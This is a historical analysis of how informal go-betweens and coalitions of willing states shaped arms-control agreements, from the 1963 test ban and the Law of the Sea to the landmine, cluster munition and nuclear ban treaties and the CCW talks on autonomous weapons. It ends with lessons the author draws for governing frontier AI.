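Kennedy was less impressed. In his *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, written in December 1962 and released the next month, he pointed out that none of the American signatories was a seismologist or represented the government. He also objected that the proposed Soviet sites lay outside the areas with the most earthquakes, where the stations would be most useful. Khrushchev credited the idea to two British scientists, while Kennedy had heard that it was a Soviet proposal. If that was true, the Soviet government may have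 been using Pugwash to float an idea of its own.

The proposal for black boxes reached official talks in New York in January 1963. The two governments agreed on three sites for the boxes in each country, but the Americans wanted at least seven in the Soviet Union and the Soviets refused to accept more than three. The Americans also regarded the boxes as an addition to inspections, so the two sides kept arguing over the inspection quota.

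### Cousins and the misunderstanding

Norman Cousins edited the *Saturday Review*, an American magazine, and co-chaired SANE, which campaigned against nuclear testing, so he was an advocate as well as a go-between. According to Wittner's *Norman Cousins and the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963*, his first mission came from Pope John XXIII, who asked him to see Khrushchev about improving relations between the Vatican and the Kremlin. Cousins visited Kennedy before leaving and offered to carry a message. Kennedy asked him to persuade Khrushchev that the administration wanted peaceful relations and a test ban.

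Cousins talked with Khrushchev for more than three hours in December 1962. A few days later Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy accepting two or three inspections a year, a letter that Jacobson and Stein say left Kennedy "exhilarated". The offer predated Cousins's visit. Dean reported by telegram that in early November Kuznetsov had read him a memorandum from Khrushchev with the same figures. Cousins may have given Khrushchev some confidence that Kennedy would take the offer seriously.

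Khrushchev believed that he was accepting American terms. In his letter, he claimed that Dean had told Kuznetsov two to four inspections would be enough. Dean denied this. He said he had answered "emphatically no" to two or three and later named eight to ten. But he also recalled that he decided to say what a "small" number of inspections meant only after Kuznetsov reminded him of an earlier remark using that word.

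A second source of the confusion was Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser. Soviet delegates said Wiesner had told the Soviet scientist Yevgeny Fedorov, in two informal meetings that October, that a quota of two or three would open the way to a treaty. Jacobson and Stein note that American officials never denied this, but insisted that no official representative had offered such a figure. The Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation Between Secretary of State Rusk and the Editor* records that another Soviet contact, Zhukov, told Cousins he had heard the same thing from Wiesner himself. Carl Kaysen, a White House aide, says in an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that Soviet officials thought they had also received the message from George Kistiakowsky, President Eisenhower's former science adviser. Kaysen admits he heard these stories second-hand.

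Perhaps the American scientists were urging their Soviet colleagues to accept the principle of inspection, and the Soviets mistook an encouraging remark for an offer. Either way, deniability made things worse, because Washington could disown the figure after Khrushchev had persuaded the rest of the Soviet leadership to accept it. When Kennedy asked for more inspections, Khrushchev felt the Americans had tricked him. The New York talks broke down at the end of January.

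American officials turned to Cousins again. Kennedy spent 80 minutes with him in March and asked him to convince Khrushchev that the United States wanted a treaty. In April Cousins spent six hours at Khrushchev's country retreat and found him angry and suspicious. By the end Khrushchev had accepted that the dispute was "an honest misunderstanding", though he said the next move was Kennedy's. This is the best evidence of Cousins's influence, since he was asked to change Khrushchev's mind about Kennedy's intentions and apparently did. He could not have settled the inspection dispute itself. Jacobson and Stein suspect that it was about more than the quota, because the Soviets refused to discuss how an inspection would work.

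Cousins then urged Kennedy to make a dramatic speech about peace. Kennedy gave one at American University in Washington on 10 June 1963, announcing a halt to American tests in the atmosphere and new talks in Moscow. Wittner says that the speechwriter Theodore Sorensen worked from a draft by Cousins. Kaysen remembers the speech as Sorensen's initiative, with several officials, including Kaysen, sending in notes. Both accounts could be true, since Sorensen did not circulate what others sent him. Allen Pietrobon (2016), who used secret White House recordings, thinks earlier historians overlooked Cousins's importance.

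### How a partial ban avoided the dispute

The governments ended their dispute over inspections by leaving underground tests out of the treaty. Each side could use its own equipment to watch for tests in the atmosphere, in outer space or under water, and Khrushchev observed in September 1962 that the United States no longer demanded international controls on them. The United States and Britain had proposed a draft treaty covering only these three environments a month earlier, so the text did not come from Pugwash or Cousins.

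A Soviet condition had held up the partial test ban. Khrushchev thought a partial ban would give the public a false impression that the arms race was ending, and he wanted a pause in underground testing to go with it, for five years if necessary. Kennedy replied in *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev* that he could not ask the Senate to approve a treaty that would lapse if the underground talks failed. By July 1963 Khrushchev had dropped the condition.

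The American delegation still arrived in Moscow expecting to discuss a complete ban. It had brought a seismologist, Frank Press, who knew many Soviet colleagues. Kaysen, who was on the trip, recalls that Press telephoned all of them and found that every one was out of town or unavailable. Press concluded that there would be no complete ban and went home within two days. Negotiators initialled the partial treaty on 25 July, and the three foreign ministers signed it on 5 August.

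Cousins helped run the public campaign for ratification, and the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. It was the first major arms control agreement of the Cold War, but it let both countries keep testing underground and did not provide for the black boxes. Other pressures had also helped produce the treaty. Kaysen thinks the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 made Kennedy more determined, and China was criticizing Khrushchev for dealing with the West at all.

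### A computer model for the seabed

The Third United Nations Conference on the Law of the Sea ran from 1973 to 1982 and tried to settle nearly every use of the oceans in one treaty. One of its hardest subjects was mining manganese nodules, metal-rich lumps on the deep seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction. Developing countries wanted an international authority to license mines, collect payments and run a mining enterprise of its own. The United States, whose companies hoped to do much of the mining, wanted payments kept low. Nobody had run a commercial deep-sea mine, so neither side really knew how much a mine could afford to pay.

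Sam and Miriam Levering, Quakers from North Carolina, worked for more than a decade to advance the UN Law of the Sea negotiations, according to FCNL (2016), the Quaker lobbying organisation in Washington. Three American organisations active at the conference became known as the Neptune Group, and the historian Ralph Levering credits them with success in supporting the talks. Quaker and Neptune organisers held informal sessions where delegates could question the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) team that had built a computer model of a deep-sea mine.

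The model used estimates of construction costs, running costs and metal prices to calculate a mining company's yearly cash flow and rate of return. Delegates could enter a proposed fee or profit share and see whether a company would still want to build the mine.

Roger Fisher's *Getting to Yes* gives the best-known account of what happened next. India, speaking for developing countries, had proposed an initial fee of $60 million per site, while the United States wanted none. A company would have to pay the fee about five years before its mine earned anything, and the model indicated that this would make mining almost impossible. It also indicated that a mine could bear some initial fee, which surprised American negotiators who had been relying on the mining companies' figures. Both sides then changed their positions.

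Timing explains much of this. Suppose a company needs a return of 15 per cent a year. A $60 million fee paid five years before the first sale costs it the equivalent of about $121 million at the date of that sale, because 60 × 1.15⁵ ≈ 121. If the authority instead collects $6 million at the end of each of the mine's first ten years, the total is still $60 million, but it is worth only about $30 million at the date of the first sale. The company's burden falls by three quarters. The authority has to wait for its money, but this matters less if it is more patient than the company.

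Profit shares also helped because the two sides disagreed about how profitable mining would be. Braeuninger and Koenig (2000) note that James Sebenius, the main historian of the financial talks, pays particular attention to such differences in how the parties judged probabilities and risk. A government that expects huge profits will value a large share of them, while a company that doubts they will ever appear gives up little by promising it. The 1982 convention followed this logic. It set an application fee of $500,000 and an annual fee of $1 million. Once production began, a company could pay either a royalty on the metals or a lower royalty plus 35 to 70 per cent of the profits, with the share rising as the mine did better.

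Sebenius (1982), in *The computer as mediator*, argues that a model which looks independent and credible can serve some of a mediator's functions by helping negotiators learn about the problem, find gains for both sides and abandon an entrenched position without "conceding" to an opponent. He saw the talks from inside the American delegation, so he was well informed but hardly detached. Fisher was using the story to promote his own method of settling disputes by objective standards. The fees moved a long way from $60 million, but it is harder to say how much of that was due to the model and how much to ordinary bargaining.

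Sebenius wrote that the kind of rationality a model provides may be irrelevant where negotiators' basic values or ideologies clash. His book *Negotiating the Law of the Sea* (1984) has the heading "Agreement in the Small, Disagreement in the Large" for its part on the financial terms.

The larger disagreement led the United States to reject the treaty after Ronald Reagan became president in 1981. His administration reviewed the nearly finished text and voted against it in April 1982. It objected to limits on seabed production, to rules that would make companies transfer mining technology, and to the authority's voting system, under which other states could outvote the United States. A cash-flow model could not resolve these objections, because they concerned who would govern the seabed. The change of government also meant that the convenors had spent years educating the delegation of an administration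 that was no longer in office.

A 1994 agreement rewrote the seabed rules to meet most of the American complaints and set aside the detailed payment formula that the model had helped to produce. The United States signed this agreement but has never ratified the convention. According to FCNL, the Senate's foreign relations committee backed ratification in 2004 and 2007, but 34 senators, just enough to block the required two-thirds vote, declared their opposition in July 2012.

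### Seismometers near the test sites

Underground testing, left unresolved in 1963, was still in dispute in the mid-1980s. The superpowers had signed a treaty in 1974 limiting underground tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States had not ratified it and accused the Soviet Union of exceeding the limit. The Reagan administration also argued that nobody could reliably verify a complete ban. In July 1985, the new Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced a unilateral halt to Soviet tests, but the United States continued testing.

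On 28 May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental organisation, signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to put three seismic stations around the main test site in each country. NRDC's *Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project Status Report* (1986) states that the project was meant to demonstrate that verification was no obstacle to a nuclear test ban. The stations would also collect data to improve estimates of the size of explosions.

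American university researchers set up the first station in eastern Kazakhstan on 9 July, according to their article *A New U.S.-U.S.S.R. Seismological Program*. On the same day, the Soviet leadership adopted a decision, *On building seismic stations* (1986), declaring the government's support for the scientists' agreement. This formal approval came six weeks after the scientists signed, and was based on a memorandum from senior figures including the foreign minister. Although the scientists signed first, they could hardly have put American equipment near a nuclear test site against the government's wishes. The Soviet government also directed the Academy, as the Los Angeles Times pointed out in *Nuclear Test Monitor Finds Going Smooth in Soviet Union* (1986).

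The local measurements mattered because seismologists estimate the size of an explosion from the strength of its tremor, and some rocks carry tremors better than others. A typical formula is *m* = *a* + 0.75 log₁₀ *Y*, where *m* is the magnitude, *Y* is the yield in kilotons and *a* depends on the geology. If an analyst uses a value of *a* suited to Nevada that is 0.3 too low for Kazakhstan, the estimated yield will be too high by a factor of 10^(0.3/0.75), or about 2.5. A Soviet test of 150 kilotons, within the legal limit, would look like one of roughly 375 kilotons. Readings from near the Soviet site could help correct the formula.

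The project detected no nuclear tests in its first weeks because the Soviets were not testing. Jonathan Berger, one of the scientists, told the Los Angeles Times in 1986 that the team was still very pleased with its data. Recordings made without a test could show how well the instruments worked and how faint a tremor they might pick up, but they could not prove that the network would detect a very small explosion, especially one muffled by a large cavity.

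The political demonstration was more convincing, because it contradicted any claim that the Soviet Union would never accept foreign monitors. In 1963 the Soviet government had argued over whether to allow three unmanned boxes or seven, but in 1986 it let in American scientists with their own equipment. NZPA-Reuter's *Soviets to monitor U.S. nuclear tests on site* reported that Soviet scientists planned to visit Nevada in return by November.

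Amramina and Pilipenko go further in *Советско-американский проект*, a Russian history of the project. They write that it proved the effectiveness of seismic monitoring, showed that the accusations of oversized Soviet tests were mistaken, and got stalled official talks moving. Official cooperation did begin soon afterwards. In 1988 each government measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site in a Joint Verification Experiment, and in 1990 they agreed on monitoring rules that brought the 1974 treaty into force. But relations between Reagan and Gorbachev had improved in many areas by then, so the sequence alone does not show that the project caused the change. The project also did not bring about the complete test ban that NRDC had wanted.

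### Did the scientists change Soviet policy?

In *Unarmed Forces* (1999), the political scientist Matthew Evangelista makes the fullest case that private go-betweens influenced Soviet policy. He used Russian archives and interviews to study policy on nuclear testing, missile defence and conventional forces from Khrushchev to Yeltsin. He argues that Soviet leaders could choose between moderate and hard-line responses to the West, and that contacts with foreign scientists, doctors and activists at times played a crucial part in their choosing moderate ones. Because Soviet society was closed, outsiders could supply information and ideas that officials would not otherwise have had.

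The rival account is that leaders had already made up their minds and used the scientists to carry messages or make a decision look respectable. Governments certainly tried to control them. *Article Review Forum No. 852* (Evangelista, Clavarino and colleagues, 2019), a discussion of new research on Pugwash, describes how the Chinese government managed its delegation to serve state interests, although participants were supposed to speak only for themselves. American participants also kept in close contact with the White House at times. Lodovica Clavarino suggests that historians should study a regime's influence on the scientists as well as their influence on it.

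The dates partly support the sceptics. The Soviet government had offered three inspections two years before the London Pugwash conference, and Khrushchev had renewed the offer in writing before Cousins reached Moscow. Gorbachev stopped testing ten months before NRDC signed its agreement. In these cases outsiders did more to explain or demonstrate a Soviet position than to create it. That can still be useful, since a government that wants to prove its sincerity to an adversary may need witnesses the adversary trusts.

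Missile defence is a better case for Evangelista. American scientists at Pugwash argued that missile defences were dangerous, because each side would build more missiles to get through them and might fear losing its ability to retaliate. Their Soviet colleagues did not accept this at first, and Evangelista and colleagues note that the Americans had to work hard to persuade them. In 1972 the two governments signed a treaty limiting such defences. *Unarmed Forces*, a favourable review of Evangelista's book (Abrams, 2001), treats the spread of this idea as central to his account of the Brezhnev years. Soviet scientists came to support a view they had first resisted, which is hard to explain if their government had sent them only to promote its existing policy. Cost and the American lead in technology may also have mattered.

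The archives do not settle the argument neatly. Evangelista found particularly valuable a 1972 report by Mikhail Millionshchikov, the head of the Soviet Pugwash group, on the group's first fifteen years. Millionshchikov wrote it to justify continued government support, so he had an incentive to overstate the group's influence.

The quarrel over inspections may be the clearest example of informal contacts affecting a Soviet decision. If the Soviet account is right, Khrushchev urged his colleagues to accept inspections partly because American scientists had led his people to believe that two or three would be enough. Evangelista describes this kind of influence, in which foreign experts supply information that strengthens the moderates. In this case the information was wrong, and Khrushchev said afterwards that he could not ask his colleagues for another concession.

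## Treaties negotiated to a deadline by willing states, 1996–2017

In the 1990s a group of mostly small and medium-sized states got around the consensus rule by setting a date for signing a ban on anti-personnel landmines and negotiating it without waiting for the countries that objected. Governments convened these talks themselves, while campaigners and the Red Cross supplied much of the pressure and some of the wording. Other coalitions later used the same method to negotiate treaties on cluster munitions and nuclear weapons, and some people who worked on these campaigns now work on AI.

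### Fourteen months to a landmine ban

The first attempt to ban anti-personnel mines went through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members decided by consensus. Their review conference ended in Geneva on 3 May 1996 with new restrictions on mines but no ban, although more than 40 states already wanted one. Maslen and Herby (1998) describe what followed in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*. Both were on the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) delegation at the final negotiations, so their history is well informed but hardly neutral.

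Canada invited states that favoured a ban to Ottawa that October. Fifty governments took part and 24 more observed. In his closing speech the Canadian foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, asked all governments to come back before the end of 1997 and sign a treaty, although negotiations had not begun. This surprised the delegates, and *The Ottawa Process*, a paper on lessons for campaigners, says many of them criticised it. The United States had endorsed the goal of a ban but, according to the Wilson Center, would not agree to a formal deadline.

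The president of the ICRC, the UN Secretary-General and the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL), a coalition of non-governmental organisations, all supported Axworthy immediately. In November, the Canadian government told parliament that the date would keep up the campaign's momentum and focus it on building political will (openparliament.ca, 1996).

Austria circulated a draft treaty within weeks. It then revised that single text after each round of criticism, much as Carter had at Camp David, but with more than a hundred governments commenting. They discussed the draft in Vienna in February 1997, debated verification in Bonn in April and received a third version in Brussels in June. Human Rights Watch (2011), a member of the campaign, recalls that many other meetings involved no drafting and were held to win over doubtful governments.

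The drafts changed mostly where governments said they could not comply:

| Subject | First Austrian draft, 1996 | Adopted treaty, 1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | A mine "primarily designed" to be exploded by a person | A mine "designed" to be exploded by a person |
| Destroying stockpiles | Within one year, or two with a deferral | Within four years |
| Clearing mined land | Within five years, or seven with an extension | Within ten years, with renewable extensions of up to ten |
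| Leaving the treaty | 90 days' notice | Six months' notice, with no exit during an armed conflict |

The organisers also required governments to accept the principle of a ban before they could vote on the details. At Brussels, 97 of the 156 states attending signed a declaration supporting a comprehensive ban. Only states that supported the declaration could take part fully in the final conference in Oslo that September, while the rest could only observe.

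At Oslo, states could decide any question by a two-thirds majority if they could not reach consensus. This rule protected the draft, because amendments also needed two thirds. According to lagen.nu, a Swedish legal website, 89 states adopted the final text. If all 89 had voted on an amendment, it would have needed 60 votes, so any 30 states could have blocked it.

The delegates never voted, so the rule went unused. The South African chairman, Jakob Selebi, confirmed this to Velin (1997), who reported from the conference in *Stage Three Of The Ottawa Process*. Selebi could judge where the majority stood and move on, and a delegation that knew it would lose had little reason to insist. Delegates proposed at least 57 amendments, yet they adopted the treaty on 18 September, ahead of schedule.

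### What the campaigners and the Red Cross contributed

Claims of influence are easier to check here than in the Cold War cases, because the drafts show what changed and when. The best example is the word "primarily", which the ICRC and the ICBL feared would let a government keep an anti-personnel mine by claiming it had some other primary purpose. They pressed for the word's removal in Vienna, where governments were about evenly divided, and the second Austrian draft left it out. But others also disliked the wording. Germany and more than 20 other delegations had already issued a statement in 1996 explaining how they interpreted it, and Austria used language from that statement for a related exemption.

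The ICRC also helped settle the argument over how long states should have to clear minefields. Several states said ten years was unrealistic, but an open-ended duty would have removed the urgency. The ICRC proposed keeping the ten-year limit and letting badly affected countries apply for more time, and the treaty does this. The ICBL obtained a provision on helping survivors return to social and economic life, but failed to get a tight numerical limit on the mines that armies may keep for training.

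The ICBL could criticise governments by name. The ICRC had to stay neutral, but its military experts could speak to armed forces that would not have listened to campaigners. At least four governments (Australia, Austria, Canada and the Netherlands) put a campaigner on their Oslo delegation. Velin notes that some of these campaigners negotiated the article on international assistance for their governments, which was extremely unusual in arms control.

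In October 1997 the Norwegian Nobel Committee gave the ICBL and its coordinator, Jody Williams, the Peace Prize. Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) quotes the committee's view that the treaty was "to a considerable extent" the result of their work. That view is fair about the pressure for a treaty, but campaigners could not have called a signing conference or written the voting rules. Diana, Princess of Wales, who had campaigned against mines, died the day before the Oslo conference opened, and her death brought it a great deal of press attention.

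### The exceptions the United States wanted

The United States announced in August 1997 that it would take part fully at Oslo. Its military wanted to keep mines for the defence of South Korea, where it stored them in warehouses near the border. It also relied on "smart" mines that destroy themselves after a set period, usually within 48 hours. The Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Prevails on Land Mines but Takes Heavy Fire* gives the military's argument that such mines rarely hurt civilians and let a commander stop an attack and then counterattack across the same ground.

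American negotiators asked for an exception for Korea, permission to keep a weapon that scatters anti-personnel mines among anti-tank mines, and a right to leave the treaty if attacked. The treaty allowed "anti-handling devices", which explode when someone tampers with an anti-tank mine. To keep the mixed weapon, the Americans proposed widening that term to include anti-personnel mines lying "near" an anti-tank mine. A negotiator told Velin this was like "painting the word 'dog' on the side of a cow."

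The other delegations had several reasons to refuse. They had already rejected another state's request to use mines in "exceptional circumstances", on the grounds that it would undermine the whole treaty, so an exception for the United States would have been hard to defend. Delegates also expected Russia and China to stay out of any clear ban, so weakening the text would gain only one more signature. African states, some of them badly mined, made up about a third of the participants and were determined to allow no exceptions. Together they had enough votes to deny the American proposals a two-thirds majority.

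The Americans then dropped the Korean exception and asked to defer parts of the treaty for nine years. The Spokesman-Review calculated that the deferral, added to the ten-year phase-out already in the text, could have delayed full compliance for up to 19 years. Canada's prime minister, Jean Chrétien, infuriated the ICBL by calling President Clinton to discuss a compromise based on the deferral. The conference refused that too, and the United States withdrew its proposals. According to the Arms Control Association, Axworthy told reporters that the states at Oslo "were not prepared to pay any price" for American participation.

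On 3 and 4 December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty in Ottawa, according to Landmine Monitor (2025), the ICBL's annual research report. Maslen and Herby give 121. The treaty entered into force in March 1999. The United States, Russia, China and India were among the states that did not sign, and The Christian Science Monitor's *World's Small Powers Bypass US and UN to Ban Land Mines* pointed out that the countries outside the treaty held more than half the world's population.

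### Cluster munitions and nuclear weapons

A cluster munition is a bomb, rocket or shell that scatters smaller explosives over a wide area. Some fail to explode and then act much like landmines. In November 2006, a few months after Israel had used large numbers of cluster munitions in Lebanon, the CCW again failed to agree to negotiate a ban. Norway offered to host talks outside the CCW. In Oslo in February 2007, 46 of the 49 governments present committed to concluding a treaty by the end of 2008.

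Norway and its partners closely followed the landmine method to negotiate a treaty banning cluster munitions. They held a series of conferences, worked with a coalition of campaigners, and required states to endorse a declaration before they could take part fully in the last round. In Dublin on 30 May 2008, 107 states adopted the treaty without a vote, and 94 signed it in Oslo that December. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel did not sign.

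This time the coalition accepted some compromises. The treaty exempts weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each is heavy, aims at a single target and can disable itself. Unlike the landmine negotiators, the drafters had found an exception that governments could describe in technical terms and campaigners could tolerate. The treaty also allows members to fight alongside allies that still use cluster munitions, which mattered to NATO countries. Britain had hoped to keep some of its stock but gave it all up during the Dublin conference.

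The nuclear ban began with three conferences on the humanitarian effects of nuclear weapons, held in Norway, Mexico and Austria in 2013 and 2014. The UN's usual forum for disarmament treaties, the Conference on Disarmament, works by consensus and had produced no treaty since the 1990s. Supporters of a ban took the matter to the UN General Assembly, where a majority could decide. On 23 December 2016 the Assembly voted by 113 to 35, with 13 abstentions, to open negotiations in 2017.

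The negotiators met in New York for about four weeks in two sessions, working from a draft by the conference president, Elayne Whyte Gómez of Costa Rica. They adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons on 7 July 2017 by 122 votes to one. The Netherlands, the only NATO member to attend, voted against, and Singapore abstained. None of the nine nuclear-armed states took part. The United States, Britain and France said the same day that they did not intend ever to join.

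| | Landmines | Cluster munitions | Nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of the process | October 1996 | February 2007 | December 2016 |
| Text adopted | September 1997 | May 2008 | July 2017 |
| States adopting it | 89 | 107 | 122 |
| In force | March 1999 | August 2010 | January 2021 |
| Major powers outside | United States, Russia, China, India | United States, Russia, China, India | All nuclear-armed states |

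Each of the three texts was finished within 16 months, but they required very different things of the states that adopted them. Many of the states behind the landmine and cluster munition treaties had stockpiles to destroy, while no country that voted for the nuclear ban owned a nuclear weapon. Renouncing a weapon is much easier for a government that has none, although the International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, which led the lobbying and won the 2017 Nobel Peace Prize, could reasonably say that the treaty was meant to change opinion first.

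### Speed against coverage

A coalition of willing states gets a strict text quickly by accepting that it will bind fewer states. The landmine ban can be compared directly with the CCW's weaker rules on mines, which remained in force alongside it. Velin expected that China, India and Pakistan, which were not going to join the ban, would have to discuss mines under the CCW rules.

Whether a strict ban with fewer members achieves more than a weaker agreement that everyone joins depends largely on what non-members do. Suppose, for illustration, that a ban's members account for 40 per cent of a weapon's use and stop completely, while non-members cut their use by a fraction *q*. Total use then falls by a fraction 0.4 + 0.6*q*. If the weaker agreement would halve total use, the ban does better only if *q* is above one sixth. But the weaker agreement may never be reached. The CCW's members, again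 working by consensus, agreed in 2013 to take up autonomous weapons and were still discussing them more than a decade later.

Defenders argue that *q* is substantial because a ban stigmatises the weapon. Maslen and Herby point to older precedents, such as the 1925 protocol against poison gas, which most states observed even though some took decades to ratify it. The United States is the best modern example of a country largely following a ban it hasn't joined. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) reports that, after declining to join the treaty, it made no new anti-personnel mines, used them only once, in Afghanistan in 2002, and exported none until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. It also paid for more mine clearance than any other country.

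Production also shrank. More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines. Landmine Monitor (2025) lists 12 that still make them or reserve the right to, all outside the treaty. Of these, only India, Myanmar, Russia and South Korea appeared to be actively producing or developing them.

It is hard to say how much of American restraint the treaty caused. The United States stopped exporting mines in 1992, five years before any country signed, so the treaty cannot explain why that restraint began. The wider campaign against mines was already under way and might explain it. The United States may also have had little use for mines, since it had precision weapons and no threatened land border.

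Critics reply that the ban binds the states that matter least. Russia has used mines extensively in Ukraine since 2022. Myanmar's army has laid them every year since Landmine Monitor began reporting in 1999. ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports new use by Iran and North Korea, and by armed groups in a dozen countries, many of them parties to the treaty. If the stigma were strong, it should have deterred these users.

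The criticism applies better to military balance than to the treaty's humanitarian purpose of protecting people from mines, for which Angola and Mozambique mattered a great deal. Members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, and Global Rift reports that the number of contaminated countries fell from 99 in 1999 to 57 in 2024. Casualty figures are less useful because they measure different things. RFE/RL (1997) cited an estimate of some 26,000 deaths and injuries a year, while the 6,929 that researchers recorded in 2025 were known cases, including some caused by other explosives left over from war. The 2025 total was also the highest recorded since 2020.

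The evidence for stigma is weaker in the other two cases. The last American manufacturer of cluster munitions stopped making them in 2016, but the United States began sending them from its stocks to Ukraine in 2023. Nuclear-armed states have changed their behavior even less. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated that China had about 270 warheads in 2017 and at least 600 in 2025.

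### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

No state left the landmine treaty for a quarter of a century. Between June and August 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland gave notice that they would withdraw, citing the threat from Russia. The three Baltic states had left by the end of December, Finland left in January 2026, and Poland left on 20 February. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025.

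These governments intend to have new mines made. Erling, Florkiewicz and Charlish (2026) reported in *Poland can mine border within 48 hours after Ottawa Convention exit* that Poland would make anti-personnel mines for the first time since the Cold War and might export them to Ukraine. Finland's armed forces want a million mines from Finnish manufacturers, according to Demokraatti's *Puolustusvoimat* (2026). They have set aside about €100 million, or roughly €100 a mine, and hope production will start in 2028.

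Ukraine could not leave in the same way, because a withdrawal has no effect while the departing state is fighting a war. This rule was a compromise reached at Oslo, where some states had wanted no right of withdrawal at all because governments would be most tempted to use it in wartime. In July 2025 Ukraine instead announced that it was "suspending" the treaty. The other members ruled in December that the treaty does not allow this, but they could not make Ukraine comply, and Landmine Monitor has found that Ukraine is using mines.

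The United States changed its policy on mines in the same month. Abramson describes a directive from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth that removed geographical limits on American use of mines and let field commanders decide where to lay self-deactivating ones.

Five of the treaty's 166 members left, and Lebanon has since joined, bringing the total to 162. But those that left were among the members with the strongest military reason to want mines. Finland had doubts from the start. It attended the Oslo conference only as an observer, asked for a much longer period to destroy stockpiles, and did not join until 2012. The stigma against mines was apparently enough to persuade such countries to join in peacetime, but not to keep them in once they feared invasion. The 1997 deadline probably did not cause the departures, since more months of drafting would not have prevented a war 25 years later.

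### Why frontier AI is a harder case

*The Ottawa Process* says that governments chose the landmine campaign "with one eye on future glory and the other on practicality." Mines were a practical target partly because dozens of countries made them and many more owned them, so a coalition without the great powers could still destroy millions of mines. By contrast, a few companies in the United States and China build the most capable AI models. Suppose a coalition without those two countries accounted for 5 per cent of the dangerous development. By the calculation above, its ban would reduce the danger more than a universal agreement that halved it only if outsiders cut their own dangerous development by more than 47 per cent. Having so few producers could make a direct deal between them easier, but that would be a different method.

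A second difficulty is that governments are reluctant to give up weapons with military value. The Pentagon would not part with even the mines it kept in warehouses, and Finland and Poland went back to this cheap weapon when they felt threatened. Governments expect advanced AI to be much more useful than mines, in intelligence and cyber operations as well as on the battlefield, so they are likely to resist limits on it harder and abandon them sooner.

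The negotiators at Oslo could also define what they were banning, though they still argued over one adverb and over how near an anti-personnel mine could lie to an anti-tank mine. A frontier AI model, by contrast, has no single purpose. The same system can find a software flaw for an engineer who wants to repair it or an attacker who wants to exploit it, and any limit based on computing power will go out of date as methods improve. Prohibiting a particular use, such as letting software decide to launch a nuclear weapon, is closer to the landmine ban because diplomats can define it in a sentence.

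Checking compliance with even that sentence would be difficult. The landmine treaty relies on members' own reports and occasional fact-finding missions, and the ICRC had urged governments not to let verification delay the ban. Governments could accept this because a member that hid some mines would gain little. Some at Oslo were uncomfortable with the result, and one senior source told Velin that the loose system set a bad precedent. A state might gain a great deal by cheating on an AI treaty, so a quick treaty that postponed verification would leave out the part its members most needed.

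## Talks on autonomous weapons under a consensus rule, 2013–2026

Autonomous weapons identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. Human Rights Watch called for a ban on them in November 2012. In April 2013, it and other groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London. Jody Williams, who had coordinated the campaign to ban landmines, was one of the founders. The coalition, now called Stop Killer Robots, has grown to more than 250 organisations.

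Governments took up the subject within months. A UN human rights expert, Christof Heyns, proposed a moratorium on autonomous weapons in May 2013, and in November the members of the CCW, the 1980 weapons convention, accepted a French proposal to discuss them. This timing is the best evidence of the campaign's influence, although Heyns was already studying the problem independently.

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) was a reasonable choice of forum for talks on autonomous weapons, although it had failed to ban landmines. It is a framework treaty with separate protocols for different weapons, and in 1995 its members banned blinding lasers before any army had used them in war. Its 128 parties include the United States, Russia, China, India and Israel. After three years of informal meetings, the parties created a Group of Governmental Experts, which first met in 2017. Despite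 the name, its members are government delegations. Campaigners and the Red Cross can attend and speak but have no part in decisions.

### Eleven principles and a draft text

The consensus rule can make agreement unlikely even when almost every government is willing. If each of the 128 parties independently had a 99 per cent chance of accepting a text, the chance that all of them would accept it would be 0.99¹²⁸, or about 28 per cent. In practice, governments do not decide independently, since one that dislikes a text can stay quiet and let another take the blame for objecting.

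Russia also used procedure to slow the work. In 2018 it insisted on cutting the 2019 meetings from ten days to seven, and in March 2022 it refused to accept the group's agenda, so delegates had to meet informally.

In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles. The main ones are that the law of war applies to autonomous weapons, that humans remain responsible for their use, and that governments should review whether new weapons are lawful. Others deal with hacking, theft by terrorists and the protection of civilian technology. The principles don't prohibit any weapon or specify how much control a person must have. At the December 2021 Review Conference, many states wanted to start negotiating a treaty. Russia, the United States and India were among those opposed, and the conference agreed only to hold ten more days of discussion.

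The group's 2023 mandate was to write elements of a possible instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether it would be binding. According to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), the Dutch chair then developed a single negotiating text, known as the "rolling text". It defined the weapons, prohibited those that nobody could use lawfully, and required "context-appropriate human judgement and control" over the others. By September 2026, 76 states were willing to negotiate on the basis of this text, including 70 CCW parties, a majority of the membership.

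The United States and Russia proposed late changes at the group's final session that month. A senior diplomat quoted in *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (Le Poidevin, 2026) said the American position had hardened over the previous six months. The United States had also formally asked at least six governments to back its position.

NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026) summarises a Washington Post account of what followed. In about 15 hours of closed talks, American and Russian diplomats removed requirements that the weapons be predictable and reliable, that users take ethics into account, and that people verify AI-identified targets before a strike. Each of the two countries had about ten lawyers there, nearly twice the size of other delegations, and smaller teams struggled to keep up. But the treaty's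 supporters had also been active in the talks. Automated Decision Research, which has links to the campaign, found that 13 of the 26 countries that spoke most at the March session favoured a treaty and eight did not support one.

The parties agreed on the remaining text on 5 September. It included a definition of lethal autonomous weapons, according to Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), and the Dutch government called it a breakthrough.

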